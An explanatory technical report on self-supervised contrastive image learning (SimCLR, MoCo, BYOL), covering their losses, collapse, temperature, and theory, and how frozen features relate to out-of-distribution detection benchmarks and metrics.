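# Self-supervised contrastive learning (SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL) and what its features reveal about out-of-distribution inputs

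## Learning without labels, and two questions about unfamiliar inputs

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on data that nobody has labelled. In supervised learning, people first attach an answer to each example, such as "truck" or "bird" for a photograph, and the network learns to reproduce the answers. A self-supervised method instead creates a training task from the data itself. For text, the task may be to predict hidden words. For images, a popular task is to alter the same picture in two ways and train the network to give both versions nearly the same output. Among the best-known methods of this kind, SimCLR and MoCo also train the network to tell these versions apart from altered copies of other pictures, called negative examples, while BYOL uses no negative examples.

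Learning without labels is attractive partly because it avoids the cost of labeling. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medicine, where labels are expensive and developers may not know in advance what task the network will serve. It also mentions SEER, an image model trained on 1 billion pictures.

### Encoders, embeddings and views

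An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called the input's embedding, or its features. These numbers give the input a position in a space with many dimensions, where similar images should be near each other. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, use a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers.

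Most methods add a second, much smaller network on top, called the projection head. In the same work, it compresses the 2,048 numbers to 128, and the training loss (the quantity that training pushes down) applies to those 128. Researchers discard the head after training. An image therefore has two embeddings, one before the head and one after it. Balestriero and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a generative model redraws images from each embedding. Pictures redrawn from the embedding before the head keep the original's colours and background, while those redrawn from the embedding after it mostly lose them. Researchers who look for signs of unfamiliar inputs in the features therefore need to specify which embedding they use.

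The altered copies are called views. To make one, Chen and colleagues crop a random part of the image and resize it to the original dimensions, distort its colours at random, and blur it. They do this twice to each image, with new random choices each time, and the two views form a positive pair. A view of any other image is a negative.

The recipe determines which differences training treats as irrelevant. If views differ in colour, the network learns to ignore colour, at least partly. This helps it tell dogs from trucks, but Balestriero and colleagues cite work in which colour distortion does not help on some other tasks. Ignoring such differences also means that an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in a property the recipe randomly changes may well have features close to those of familiar inputs.

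### Why pulling views together is not enough

To say that two embeddings are close, one needs a measure. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long.

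Cosine similarity ignores length, so using it amounts to scaling every embedding to length one. This places them all on the unit sphere, the surface of a sphere of radius one (also called a hypersphere, since it usually has far more than three dimensions). *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) gives two reasons for doing this. Without a fixed length, a network could make its predictions look arbitrarily confident by stretching its embeddings. And if the images of one class form a tight cluster on a sphere, a flat cut separates them from everything else, which makes classification easy.

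If the loss rewards only high similarity between two views of the same image, the network can minimize it by outputting the same vector for every image. In this failure, called collapse, all positive pairs have a similarity of 1, but the embedding contains no information about the input.

In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) deliberately produced collapse. They trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, with a loss equal to minus the cosine similarity, so the lowest possible loss was −1. They ran two versions that differed only in one operation, which blocks part of the training signal. Without the operation, the loss quickly reached −1 and the embeddings after the projection head stopped varying from image to image. A simple classifier on the features scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories.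 With the operation, accuracy was 67.7%. Chen and He caution that chance-level accuracy alone would not prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can score just as badly. Showing collapse requires both the minimal loss and the constant outputs.

Wang and Isola produced the same failure by changing the balance between two terms in their loss, one that pulled views of the same input together and another that spread all embeddings over the sphere. When they gave the first term far too much weight, the network mapped every input to the same vector. The features stayed good, and the exact balance mattered little, as long as the first term had less than about four times the weight of the second.

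Collapse can also be partial. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still vary, but only along a few directions. Balestriero and colleagues describe this as affecting the embedding after the head but not the one before it. Newer work suggests that the encoder can collapse too. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, studied models that learn by predicting embeddings and found that this could happen even while a constraint kept the head's output well spread. Over ten random seeds, half of their runs collapsed, and none did once they added a constraint on the encoder itself.

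### Testing frozen features

After training without labels, researchers usually test the embeddings by fixing the encoder's weights and measuring how well a very simple classifier performs on the encoder's output. Embeddings from an encoder with fixed weights are called frozen features. Labels are used only in this test.

One test is k-nearest-neighbour classification. The tester embeds a set of labelled images and a new image, finds the k labelled images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the new one's, and lets them vote on its class. Closer neighbours often get a bigger vote, with weight exp(similarity / T) for some small constant T. For example, *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses 200 neighbours and T = 0.1, so a neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with similarity 0.8.

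The other test, the linear probe, is the most popular. The tester trains a single linear layer on the frozen features. This layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Such a simple classifier can do little to separate the classes itself, so high accuracy means that the encoder has already separated them.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Balestriero and colleagues report that research on networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images has challenged linear probes, because their results do not correlate with performance after fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights. Frozen features still have a clear advantage for studying unfamiliar inputs, since whatever we find in them must come from the original training.

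### A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a zebra

A classifier trained to recognise dogs, cats and horses in photographs can be given two kinds of unfamiliar input. One is a pencil sketch of a dog, which looks nothing like the training photographs but should still be labelled "dog". The other is a photograph of a zebra, which is familiar in style but belongs to none of the three classes. The classifier will probably label it "horse", but we would like some signal that the animal is new.

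Robustness is the ability to classify the sketch correctly, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing the zebra. Data from the same source as the reference data are in-distribution (ID). Both the sketch and the zebra are OOD in the broad sense.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines the difference formally, with X for inputs and Y for labels. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the set of labels stays the same, as with the sketch. In semantic shift, the distribution of labels P(Y) changes because new classes appear, as with the zebra. This also changes P(X), since new classes generally look different.

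Terminology in this field is inconsistent, which can confuse readers of the original papers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, reserves "OOD" for semantic shift, so a blurry photo of a dog counts as ID. Other papers use "OOD generalisation" for what this report calls robustness. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) separates three related terms with an example in which horses are the normal data. A zebra is then an anomaly, a Falabella (a miniature breed) is an outlier, meaning a rare but genuine horse, and a breed the network has never seen is a novelty. Many authors use all these terms interchangeably.

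A system's use determines whether it should correctly classify inputs under covariate shift, such as the sketch, or flag them. Yang and colleagues give medical imaging as a case where developers may want a model to refuse anything that departs from its training data, including images from a different scanner.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score for how familiar it seems. To evaluate the detector, researchers collect its scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs and check how well the two groups separate.

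The standard summary is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three OOD inputs, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The ID input therefore has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

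A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A score below 50% means that the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. RankFeat, one of the detectors in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, scored 38% on a set of plainly different images.

The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of the four ID inputs means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.4. One of the three OOD inputs (the one at 0.7) also passes, so the FPR@95 is 33%.

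AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. An earlier baseline detector had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR@95 of 34.7%, meaning it accepted about a third of the unfamiliar images as familiar. Their own detector raised the AUROC to 99.1% and cut the FPR@95 to 4.3%.

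Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as the "positive" class, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy example, this makes FPR@95 50% instead of 33%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

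Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the rest, the detector raises about 50 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 OOD inputs, only about one alarm in six is genuine.

### Near and far

Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the reference data, are usually much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, a typical near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs from 100 other classes, such as apples and bottles. Both sets come from the same larger collection, so their images differ in subject but hardly at all in style. A typical far-OOD set is SVHN, which consists of photographs of house-number digits.

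According to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is hard for people as well, whereas its detectors reached an AUROC of around 98% or more on CIFAR against SVHN. But high scores on far-OOD data may be weak evidence of understanding. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a simple model of low-level image statistics could detect covariate shift almost perfectly without knowing what the images show.

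The line between near and far is partly a matter of convention. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by subject, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. A gap between the two groups is therefore expected, and the best detector they applied to an ordinary ImageNet classifier scored 95.7% on the far sets and 78.2% on the near ones. Far sets are not always easier, though. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, the simplest baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score, did slightly worse on the far group (77.8%) than on the near group (80.3%).

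Covariate shift complicates detection, because a detector that reacts to anything odd-looking will flag the sketch of the dog along with the zebra. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known ImageNet classes to the ID test set. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54%, which is a failure of robustness. The same baseline detector's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than 10%. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) likewise reports that current detectors could not flag a large share of new classes without also flagging many shifted images of old ones.

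*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It graded groups of images by the amount of semantic and covariate shift. Most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift, and their scores changed little with covariate shift. Different set-ups probably account for part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured whether shifted images of known classes pass as familiar, while the graded comparison measured how well detectors pick out groups that differ from the reference data to varying degrees. A detector could do well on the second test and still flag every sketch of a dog as unfamiliar.

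## SimCLR and MoCo, which learn by telling images apart

Chen and colleagues at Google introduced SimCLR in February 2020, and the recipe for making views in the previous section is theirs. Facebook's AI lab had introduced MoCo, short for Momentum Contrast, three months earlier. Both methods train an encoder with a loss called InfoNCE, under which the network has to pick out the second view of an image from among views of many other images. The main difference is that SimCLR takes those other views from the current batch, the group of images processed together in one training step, while MoCo keeps a store of embeddings from earlier steps.

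### One training step of SimCLR

Each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each, giving 2N views. The encoder f turns each view x into an embedding h = f(x). The projection head g then computes z = g(h) = W₂ · max(0, W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights. The loss uses only z.

Now take one view, i, and call the other view of the same image j. All the remaining 2N − 2 views in the batch serve as negatives. With N = 4,096, the positive competes against 8,190 of them. The loss for the pair is

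ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j) / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k) / τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all 2N − 1 views other than i, including the positive. The temperature τ (tau) is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. We can read the fraction in the brackets, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the network gives to j being the partner of i. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows as it falls. The step averages this loss over every positive pair, in both directions, and adjusts the weights of f and g to reduce it.

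Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and three negatives have similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are exp(1.6) = 4.95 for the positive and 1.82, 1.22 and 1 for the negatives. They add up to 9.00, so the positive gets a probability of 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. At a temperature of 0.1, the positive's exponential is exp(8), or about 2,981, against 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for the negatives. Its probability rises to 0.992 and the loss falls to 0.008.

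### What the temperature does

The two calculations use the same embeddings. A low temperature magnifies differences in similarity, so the network gets almost no further training signal from an example it already handles fairly well.

Temperature also determines how strongly the loss pushes on each negative. The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to the probability it receives. At a temperature of 0.5, the three negatives in the example get 45%, 30% and 25% of the total push. At 0.1, the most similar one gets 84%. Low temperatures therefore concentrate training on "hard" negatives, the ones most similar to the image. This is useful up to a point, but because there are no labels, some of the hardest negatives will be other pictures of the same kind of object, and the loss pushes those away too.

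Chen and colleagues got the best result at a temperature of 0.1, where a linear probe on ImageNet scored 64.4%, compared with 59.7% at 0.05, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1.

Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, question whether the formula suits hard negatives. The fraction in the loss is a softmax, which equals the probability that a candidate has the highest score after random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to every score. Gumbel noise has no upper limit, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. They found that the highest negative similarities from a frozen encoder had an upper limit, and that the Gumbel distribution fitted poorly near it. Their modified loss, which corrects for the limit only when a batch shows signs of it, consistently improved frozen features on five image benchmarks.

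### Which parts of SimCLR matter

Much of the SimCLR paper reports ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and measure the effect. Most of these runs lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training images), so their accuracies are lower than the final result.

In SimCLR's experiments, no single augmentation produced good features, even though the network could find the positive almost every time. Pairs of augmentations worked much better, and random cropping with colour distortion was the best pair. The likely reason is that two crops of one photograph usually have nearly the same mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour without learning anything about objects. Colour distortion prevents this. Raising its strength from an eighth of the default to the default lifted accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur brought it to 64.5%. The same changes slightly hurt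 a network trained with labels, lowering its accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%.

So success at the training task is a poor guide to the quality of the features. In another ablation, which used plain dot products instead of cosine similarity in the loss, the network found the positive about 92% of the time, more often than in any run with cosine similarity, but the linear probe scored only 57%.

Leaked information can have a similar effect. Standard ResNets contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each number using its average and spread over the images on the same processor. If both views of an image are on one processor, the network can use these statistics to tell which views belong together. SimCLR avoids this by computing the statistics over all processors, and MoCo by shuffling the images between processors before encoding one of the two views.

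Batch size matters because it determines the number of negatives. After 100 epochs, accuracy was 57.5% with batches of 256 images and 64.8% with batches of 8,192. The gap narrowed to 2.4 points after 800 epochs. The gap also depended on how the learning rate, the size of each training update, scaled with batch size. Under a different scaling rule, the small batch scored 62.8% after 100 epochs and the large one 64.8%. Much of the apparent need for huge batches in short runs therefore came from how the learning rate was scaled.

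A projection head with a hidden layer beat a linear head by about 3 points and no head by more than 10. Yet the embedding after the head was more than 10 points worse than the embedding before it. The head improves the layer before it, so researchers train with a head and then discard it.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss makes the head discard whatever differs between views, which lets the encoder keep it. To check, they added rotation, noise and an edge-detecting filter to the augmentations in separate runs, and then trained small networks to work out from an embedding which alteration an image had undergone:

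| Question | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale? | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations? | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy? | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered? | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Both embeddings had 2,048 numbers in this test, so the information was not lost through a reduction in size. Rotation was almost undetectable in the embedding after the head, so the earlier warning about unfamiliar inputs that differ only in what the recipe varies applies most strongly there. The colour row is an exception, since that embedding still contained nearly all the information about whether an image was in colour.

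After 1,000 epochs of training, SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% on the linear probe, and a version four times as wide reached 76.5%. The wide version matched a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels, but it has 375 million parameters against 24 million, and a network of the same width trained with labels scored 78.3%. SimCLR's standard ResNet-50 also did worse than its supervised counterpart in linear probes on all 12 other image datasets. SimCLR had a clear advantage when labels were scarce. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, its ResNet-50 scored 48.3%, against 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone.

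### MoCo and its queue of stored negatives

Large batches take a lot of memory. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) estimated that training with batches of 4,096 images on an eight-GPU machine would need 93 gigabytes of memory per GPU, while each GPU had only 16. MoCo avoids the need for such large batches by reusing negatives from earlier batches.

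He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, describe training as looking something up in a dictionary. One view of an image goes through the encoder and becomes a "query", q. The other view goes through a second network, the key encoder, and becomes the matching "key", k₊. The negatives are K older keys that the system has stored in a queue. The loss is

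L_q = −log [ exp(q · k₊ / τ) / Σ_{i=0}^{K} exp(q · k_i / τ) ]

where the sum covers the positive key and the K negatives. All these vectors have length one, so the dot product equals cosine similarity and the loss has the same form as SimCLR's. After each step the newest batch of keys joins the queue and the oldest batch leaves. The queue holds 65,536 keys, although a batch has only 256 images.

The difficulty is keeping the keys comparable. The oldest keys in a full queue date from 256 steps ago, and the encoder has changed since. If keys from different steps come from noticeably different encoders, the network can tell old keys from new ones for reasons that have nothing to do with the images. Training the key encoder in the usual way is impractical too, because the training signal would have to flow back through every key in the queue. Simply copying the query encoder into the key encoder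 at every step also failed. The solution is to let the key encoder trail slowly behind:

θ_k ← m θ_k + (1 − m) θ_q

Here θ_k and θ_q are the weights of the key encoder and the query encoder, and m is the momentum, 0.999 by default. The loss gradient updates only θ_q. At each step, θ_k moves a thousandth of the way towards θ_q. After 256 steps, the earlier weights still contribute 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%, of θ_k, so even the oldest keys come from a network similar to the current one. With m = 0.9, the earlier weights would contribute almost nothing.

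Experiments with a smaller queue of 4,096 keys support this explanation. With no momentum (m = 0), the loss oscillated and training failed. Accuracy was 55.2% at m = 0.9, 57.8% at 0.99, 59.0% at 0.999 and 58.9% at 0.9999. An older design stored an embedding for every image in the dataset and refreshed it only when that image came up again, so its stored embeddings came from versions of the encoder spread over a whole epoch. It scored 2.6 points below MoCo with equally many negatives.

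MoCo's ResNet-50 scored 60.6% on the linear probe, well below what SimCLR achieved soon after. Kaiming He and colleagues put more weight on transfer, meaning performance after fine-tuning on other tasks. In one PASCAL VOC object detection set-up, a network pretrained with MoCo reached an average precision of 55.9, against 53.5 for one pretrained with ImageNet labels. MoCo beat supervised pretraining on seven detection and segmentation tasks but did worse on VOC semantic segmentation. Pretraining on 940 million Instagram images instead of ImageNet helped consistently, but only a little.

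### MoCo v2 and v3, and where the field stands

For the second version of MoCo, Chen, Fan and colleagues borrowed SimCLR's projection head with a hidden layer and its blur augmentation. At the original temperature of 0.07, the new head raised accuracy only from 60.6% to 62.9%. At 0.2 it gave 66.2%, so the best temperature depends on the rest of the design. The complete recipe reached 67.5% in 200 epochs with batches of 256, which they compared with 61.9% for SimCLR at the same batch size and length of training. SimCLR reaches 64.3% in that setting with its other learning-rate rule, so a fairer gap is about 3 points instead of 5.6.

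A better linear probe score does not guarantee better transfer. Adding only blur gave a lower probe score than adding only the new head (63.4% against 66.2%) but slightly better object detection.

MoCo v3 removed the queue, the original method's main idea. Chen, Xie and He (2021) found in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that the queue added little once batches were as large as 4,096 images. They kept the slowly moving key encoder and added a small prediction network on the query side, borrowed from BYOL, which the next section covers. They wanted to train vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as language models process words.

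Training these networks was unstable, but the problem was easy to miss. Accuracy would dip and recover during training, and the final score would be only a few points low. For example, a model trained with batches of about 6,000 images scored 69.7%, compared with 72.6% for batches of 2,000. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights reduced the instability and improved accuracy by up to 1.7 points. The same trick helped SimCLR and BYOL.

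The table gives linear-probe results for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with each method, to show progress from 2019 to 2021. Some methods have higher reported figures. SimCLR, for example, reached 70.0% with a wider range of augmentations.

| Method | Year | Epochs | ImageNet linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 2019 | 200 | 60.6% |
| SimCLR | 2020 | 1,000 | 69.3% |
| MoCo v2 | 2020 | 800 | 71.1% |
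| MoCo v3 | 2021 | 800 | 73.8% |

The best vision transformer in the MoCo v3 study scored 81.0%. Frozen features from newer self-supervised encoders, notably Meta's DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), have since passed that score. SimCLR and MoCo are no longer the strongest choice for image features, but they remain useful for studying how contrastive training shapes a feature space, and much of the work on unfamiliar inputs builds on them.

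### Alignment and uniformity

A good deal of theory concerns what InfoNCE does to the arrangement of embeddings on the sphere. Wang and Isola describe it with two quantities. Alignment measures how close positive pairs are:

L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, where x and y are a positive pair

Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings as a whole spread out:

L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), where x and y are independent inputs

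E is the average, f(x) is the embedding scaled to length one, and α and t are positive constants, often both 2. Lower values of both measures are better. On the unit sphere, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the positive pair from the earlier example, with similarity 0.8, has a squared distance of 0.4. The three negatives have squared distances of 1.4, 1.8 and 2, and the uniformity formula gives −3.3 for them alone. If all embeddings were identical, it would give 0, the worst possible value.

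They proved that InfoNCE with very many negatives splits into two corresponding parts. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x) · f(y)] + E_x log E_x⁻ exp(f(x) · f(x⁻) / τ)

The first part is smallest when the two embeddings in every positive pair are identical. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if an encoder can achieve this. A finite dataset cannot satisfy both conditions, because if all views of each image share one point, the embeddings occupy only finitely many points and cannot cover the sphere evenly.

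The two measures also predicted how useful the features were. Among 306 encoders trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs, those that scored well on both were the most accurate. This is only a correlation, but when an encoder trained with a bad temperature was trained further on the measures, improving only one made its features worse and improving both made them better. Training on the two measures directly gave 81.2% accuracy on STL-10, against 80.5% for the best InfoNCE run. On sentences it did worse than InfoNCE (73.8% against 77.5% on movie reviews), so the two measures do not capture everything that matters.

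*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar embeddings don't cover the sphere evenly. The paper analyses the limit of very many negatives and treats the quality of alignment at each point of the sphere as fixed. The single best distribution then has density proportional to exp(−U/τ), where τ is the temperature and U is low at points whose positive partners lie close by. At low temperatures, nearly all the embeddings gather in the well-aligned region and spread out within it, which would leave other parts of the sphere nearly empty. This matters for detection because, if coverage were even, an unfamiliar input would always land among familiar ones and its position would be of little help. In real training, alignment changes together with the encoder, so the result describes an idealised case.

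### InfoNCE as an estimate of a density ratio

Another way to understand the loss is to ask what the best possible network would compute. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the name InfoNCE, gives the answer. Fix an image x. One candidate y comes from p(y | x), the distribution of views of x, and the others come from p(y), the distribution of views in general. Comparing how likely each arrangement is, one finds that the probability of a candidate being the positive is proportional to

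p(y | x) / p(y)

The loss is lowest when exp(sim/τ) is proportional to a density ratio. This ratio is the probability density of y as a view of x, divided by its density as a view of a random image.

The ratio has a few consequences for unfamiliar inputs. Because it divides by p(y), it measures how strongly two views go together and does not directly measure how common either one is. A rare image and a common image can therefore have equally well-matched pairs. Multiplying all the scores for one image by the same constant also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss alone does not put scores for different images on a common scale. And because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the largest value of exp(sim/τ) is at most exp(2/τ) times the smallest. This factor is about 55 at a temperature of 0.5 and nearly 500 million at 0.1, so a high temperature prevents the network from representing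 very strong associations.

Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, gives a related account of temperature. A trained embedding defines a similarity search, in which a query image retrieves other images with probabilities given by the softmax. The higher the temperature, the closer this search must be to picking images at random. Whiteley compares it with an ideal search that uses the notion of similarity built into the recipe for views. He proves that the loss with k negatives approximates a measure of the gap between the two searches, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

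The 2018 work also showed that lowering InfoNCE raises a lower bound on mutual information, the amount that one view reveals about the other. Many researchers took this to be why the method works. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They added an "anchor" class to correct the estimate of the density ratio. Their estimates of mutual information became much more accurate, but the features did not get better at later tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning density ratios with a useful structure. This fits the earlier observation, cited by Wang and Isola, that tightening the bound can make features worse.

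### When minimising the loss recovers the structure of the data

Suppose that a few hidden factors, such as an object's shape, position and lighting, generate every image. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) summarises two earlier results on whether an encoder that minimises InfoNCE recovers these factors. Both results assume infinitely many negatives.

In the first, by Zimmermann and colleagues, the hidden factors of an image form a point on a sphere, with all points equally likely. The second view comes from another point, which can be anywhere but is most likely to be nearby. An encoder that minimises the loss then recovers the hidden sphere up to a rotation or reflection, so distances between embeddings match distances between the hidden factors.

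The other result matches image augmentation more closely. It divides the factors into content, which both views share, and style, which may change between them. The encoder recovers the content and drops the style if the researcher knows the number of content factors. But it recovers the content only up to an invertible map, which may stretch and bend the space in any way that can be undone.

In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) use the term "diversity condition" for the requirement that the second view can come from anywhere in the hidden space. Real recipes generally violate it because augmentation leaves some factors untouched. Cropping and colour changes do not turn a dog into a truck, for example. The paper proves that when the condition is violated, some map that distorts distances has a lower loss than any map that preserves them.

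The hidden factors can be written as (u, v), where u stays fixed between views and v changes. Positive pairs differ only in v, so shrinking v slightly relative to u moves them closer together and improves alignment in proportion to the shrinkage. The embeddings were spread evenly before, so this small change barely reduces uniformity. The lowest loss is therefore reached by shrinking the directions that the augmentations vary somewhat, and greater network capacity does not prevent this. The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, which a particular training run may not reach.

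They tested this with a hidden sphere in three dimensions and five ways of generating data from it. They measured R², the share of variation in the hidden factors that a linear function of the embedding can explain. When the second view could come from anywhere, a generic network scored at least 0.99 in all five cases. When they held one coordinate fixed between views, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four cases and to 0.72 in the fifth, with large differences between runs. Drawing the negatives from the same restricted region as the positives brought R² to about 0.6. Networks built to match the process that generated the data, which were available in four of the five cases, scored 0.88 or more.

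Recovery may also fail simply because a setting is poorly tuned. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) compares InfoNCE with a rival method that uses no negatives, on hidden spaces of 2 to 4,096 dimensions. The rival recovered the factors almost perfectly at every dimension, while InfoNCE's success varied with the dimension. The paper attributes this to InfoNCE's width setting, which is comparable to the temperature and was not tuned for each dimension.

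Contrastive features can contain all the information about what an image shows even when the distances between them are unreliable. A trained classifier can make up for some of this distortion, but a detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs only by their distance from familiar ones cannot.

The evidence from real images is more indirect, since nobody knows their true hidden factors. Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with three networks of about 11 million parameters each. A ResNet, whose design assumes that nearby pixels belong together, did better than a vision transformer, which did better than a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images. The gaps were widest when they left cropping out of the augmentations. This fits their theory that the network's design matters more when augmentation varies fewer factors, but a simpler explanation, that ResNets learn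 better from small images, would also fit.

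## BYOL, which learns without negative examples

SimCLR and MoCo use negatives to keep embeddings apart. In June 2020, Grill, Strub and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* that an encoder can learn without negatives. Their method, BYOL, trains one network to predict the output of another, using only positive pairs.

The idea for BYOL came from an experiment that trained a network to predict the output of a frozen network with random weights for a different view of each image. A linear probe on the random network scored 1.4% on ImageNet, and a probe on the trained network scored 18.8%. Predicting a poor network's output can therefore produce a better network, which can then serve as the next target. BYOL repeats this process continuously.

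### One training step of BYOL

The online network, with weights θ, has an encoder f, a projection head g, and a small predictor q with the same design as the head. The target network, with its own weights ξ, has an encoder and a head but no predictor.

Each step starts from two views of one image, v and v′. The online network computes the embedding y = f(v), then z = g(y), and finally the prediction q(z). The target network turns v′ into z′, its own embedding after the head. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target, once both have length one:

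L = ‖ q(z)/‖q(z)‖ − z′/‖z′‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 · sim(q(z), z′)

The loss runs from 0, when the two vectors point the same way, to 4, when they point in opposite directions. BYOL then swaps the views, so that the online network sees v′ and the target network sees v, and adds the two losses.

The update treats z′ as a constant, so it changes only θ. This is the stop-gradient, whose removal caused collapse in Chen and He's experiment, described earlier. The target weights ξ then move a little towards θ, by the same moving-average rule as MoCo's key encoder. In BYOL, the momentum m starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training. At 0.996, the target's weights from 250 steps ago still contribute about 37% of its current weights. After training, only the online encoder f is kept.

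### What BYOL achieved in 2020

After 1,000 epochs, BYOL's ResNet-50 scored 74.3% on the ImageNet linear probe, 5 points above SimCLR and about 3 above MoCo v2. A deeper and wider network with 250 million parameters reached 79.6%. A ResNet-50 trained with labels still did better than BYOL's ResNet-50, scoring 76.5%, or 78.9% with a stronger training recipe. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, BYOL scored 53.2%, about 5 points above SimCLR. In linear probes on 12 other datasets, BYOL beat the supervised ResNet-50 on seven.

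BYOL also depended less than SimCLR on the choice of augmentations. With random crops alone, BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 59.4%, while SimCLR's fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. Grill and colleagues' explanation is that SimCLR can lower its loss with the colour shortcut alone, whereas BYOL's online network lowers its loss by keeping any information in the target's embedding. Reducing the batch size to 256 images did little harm, as expected for a method without negatives.

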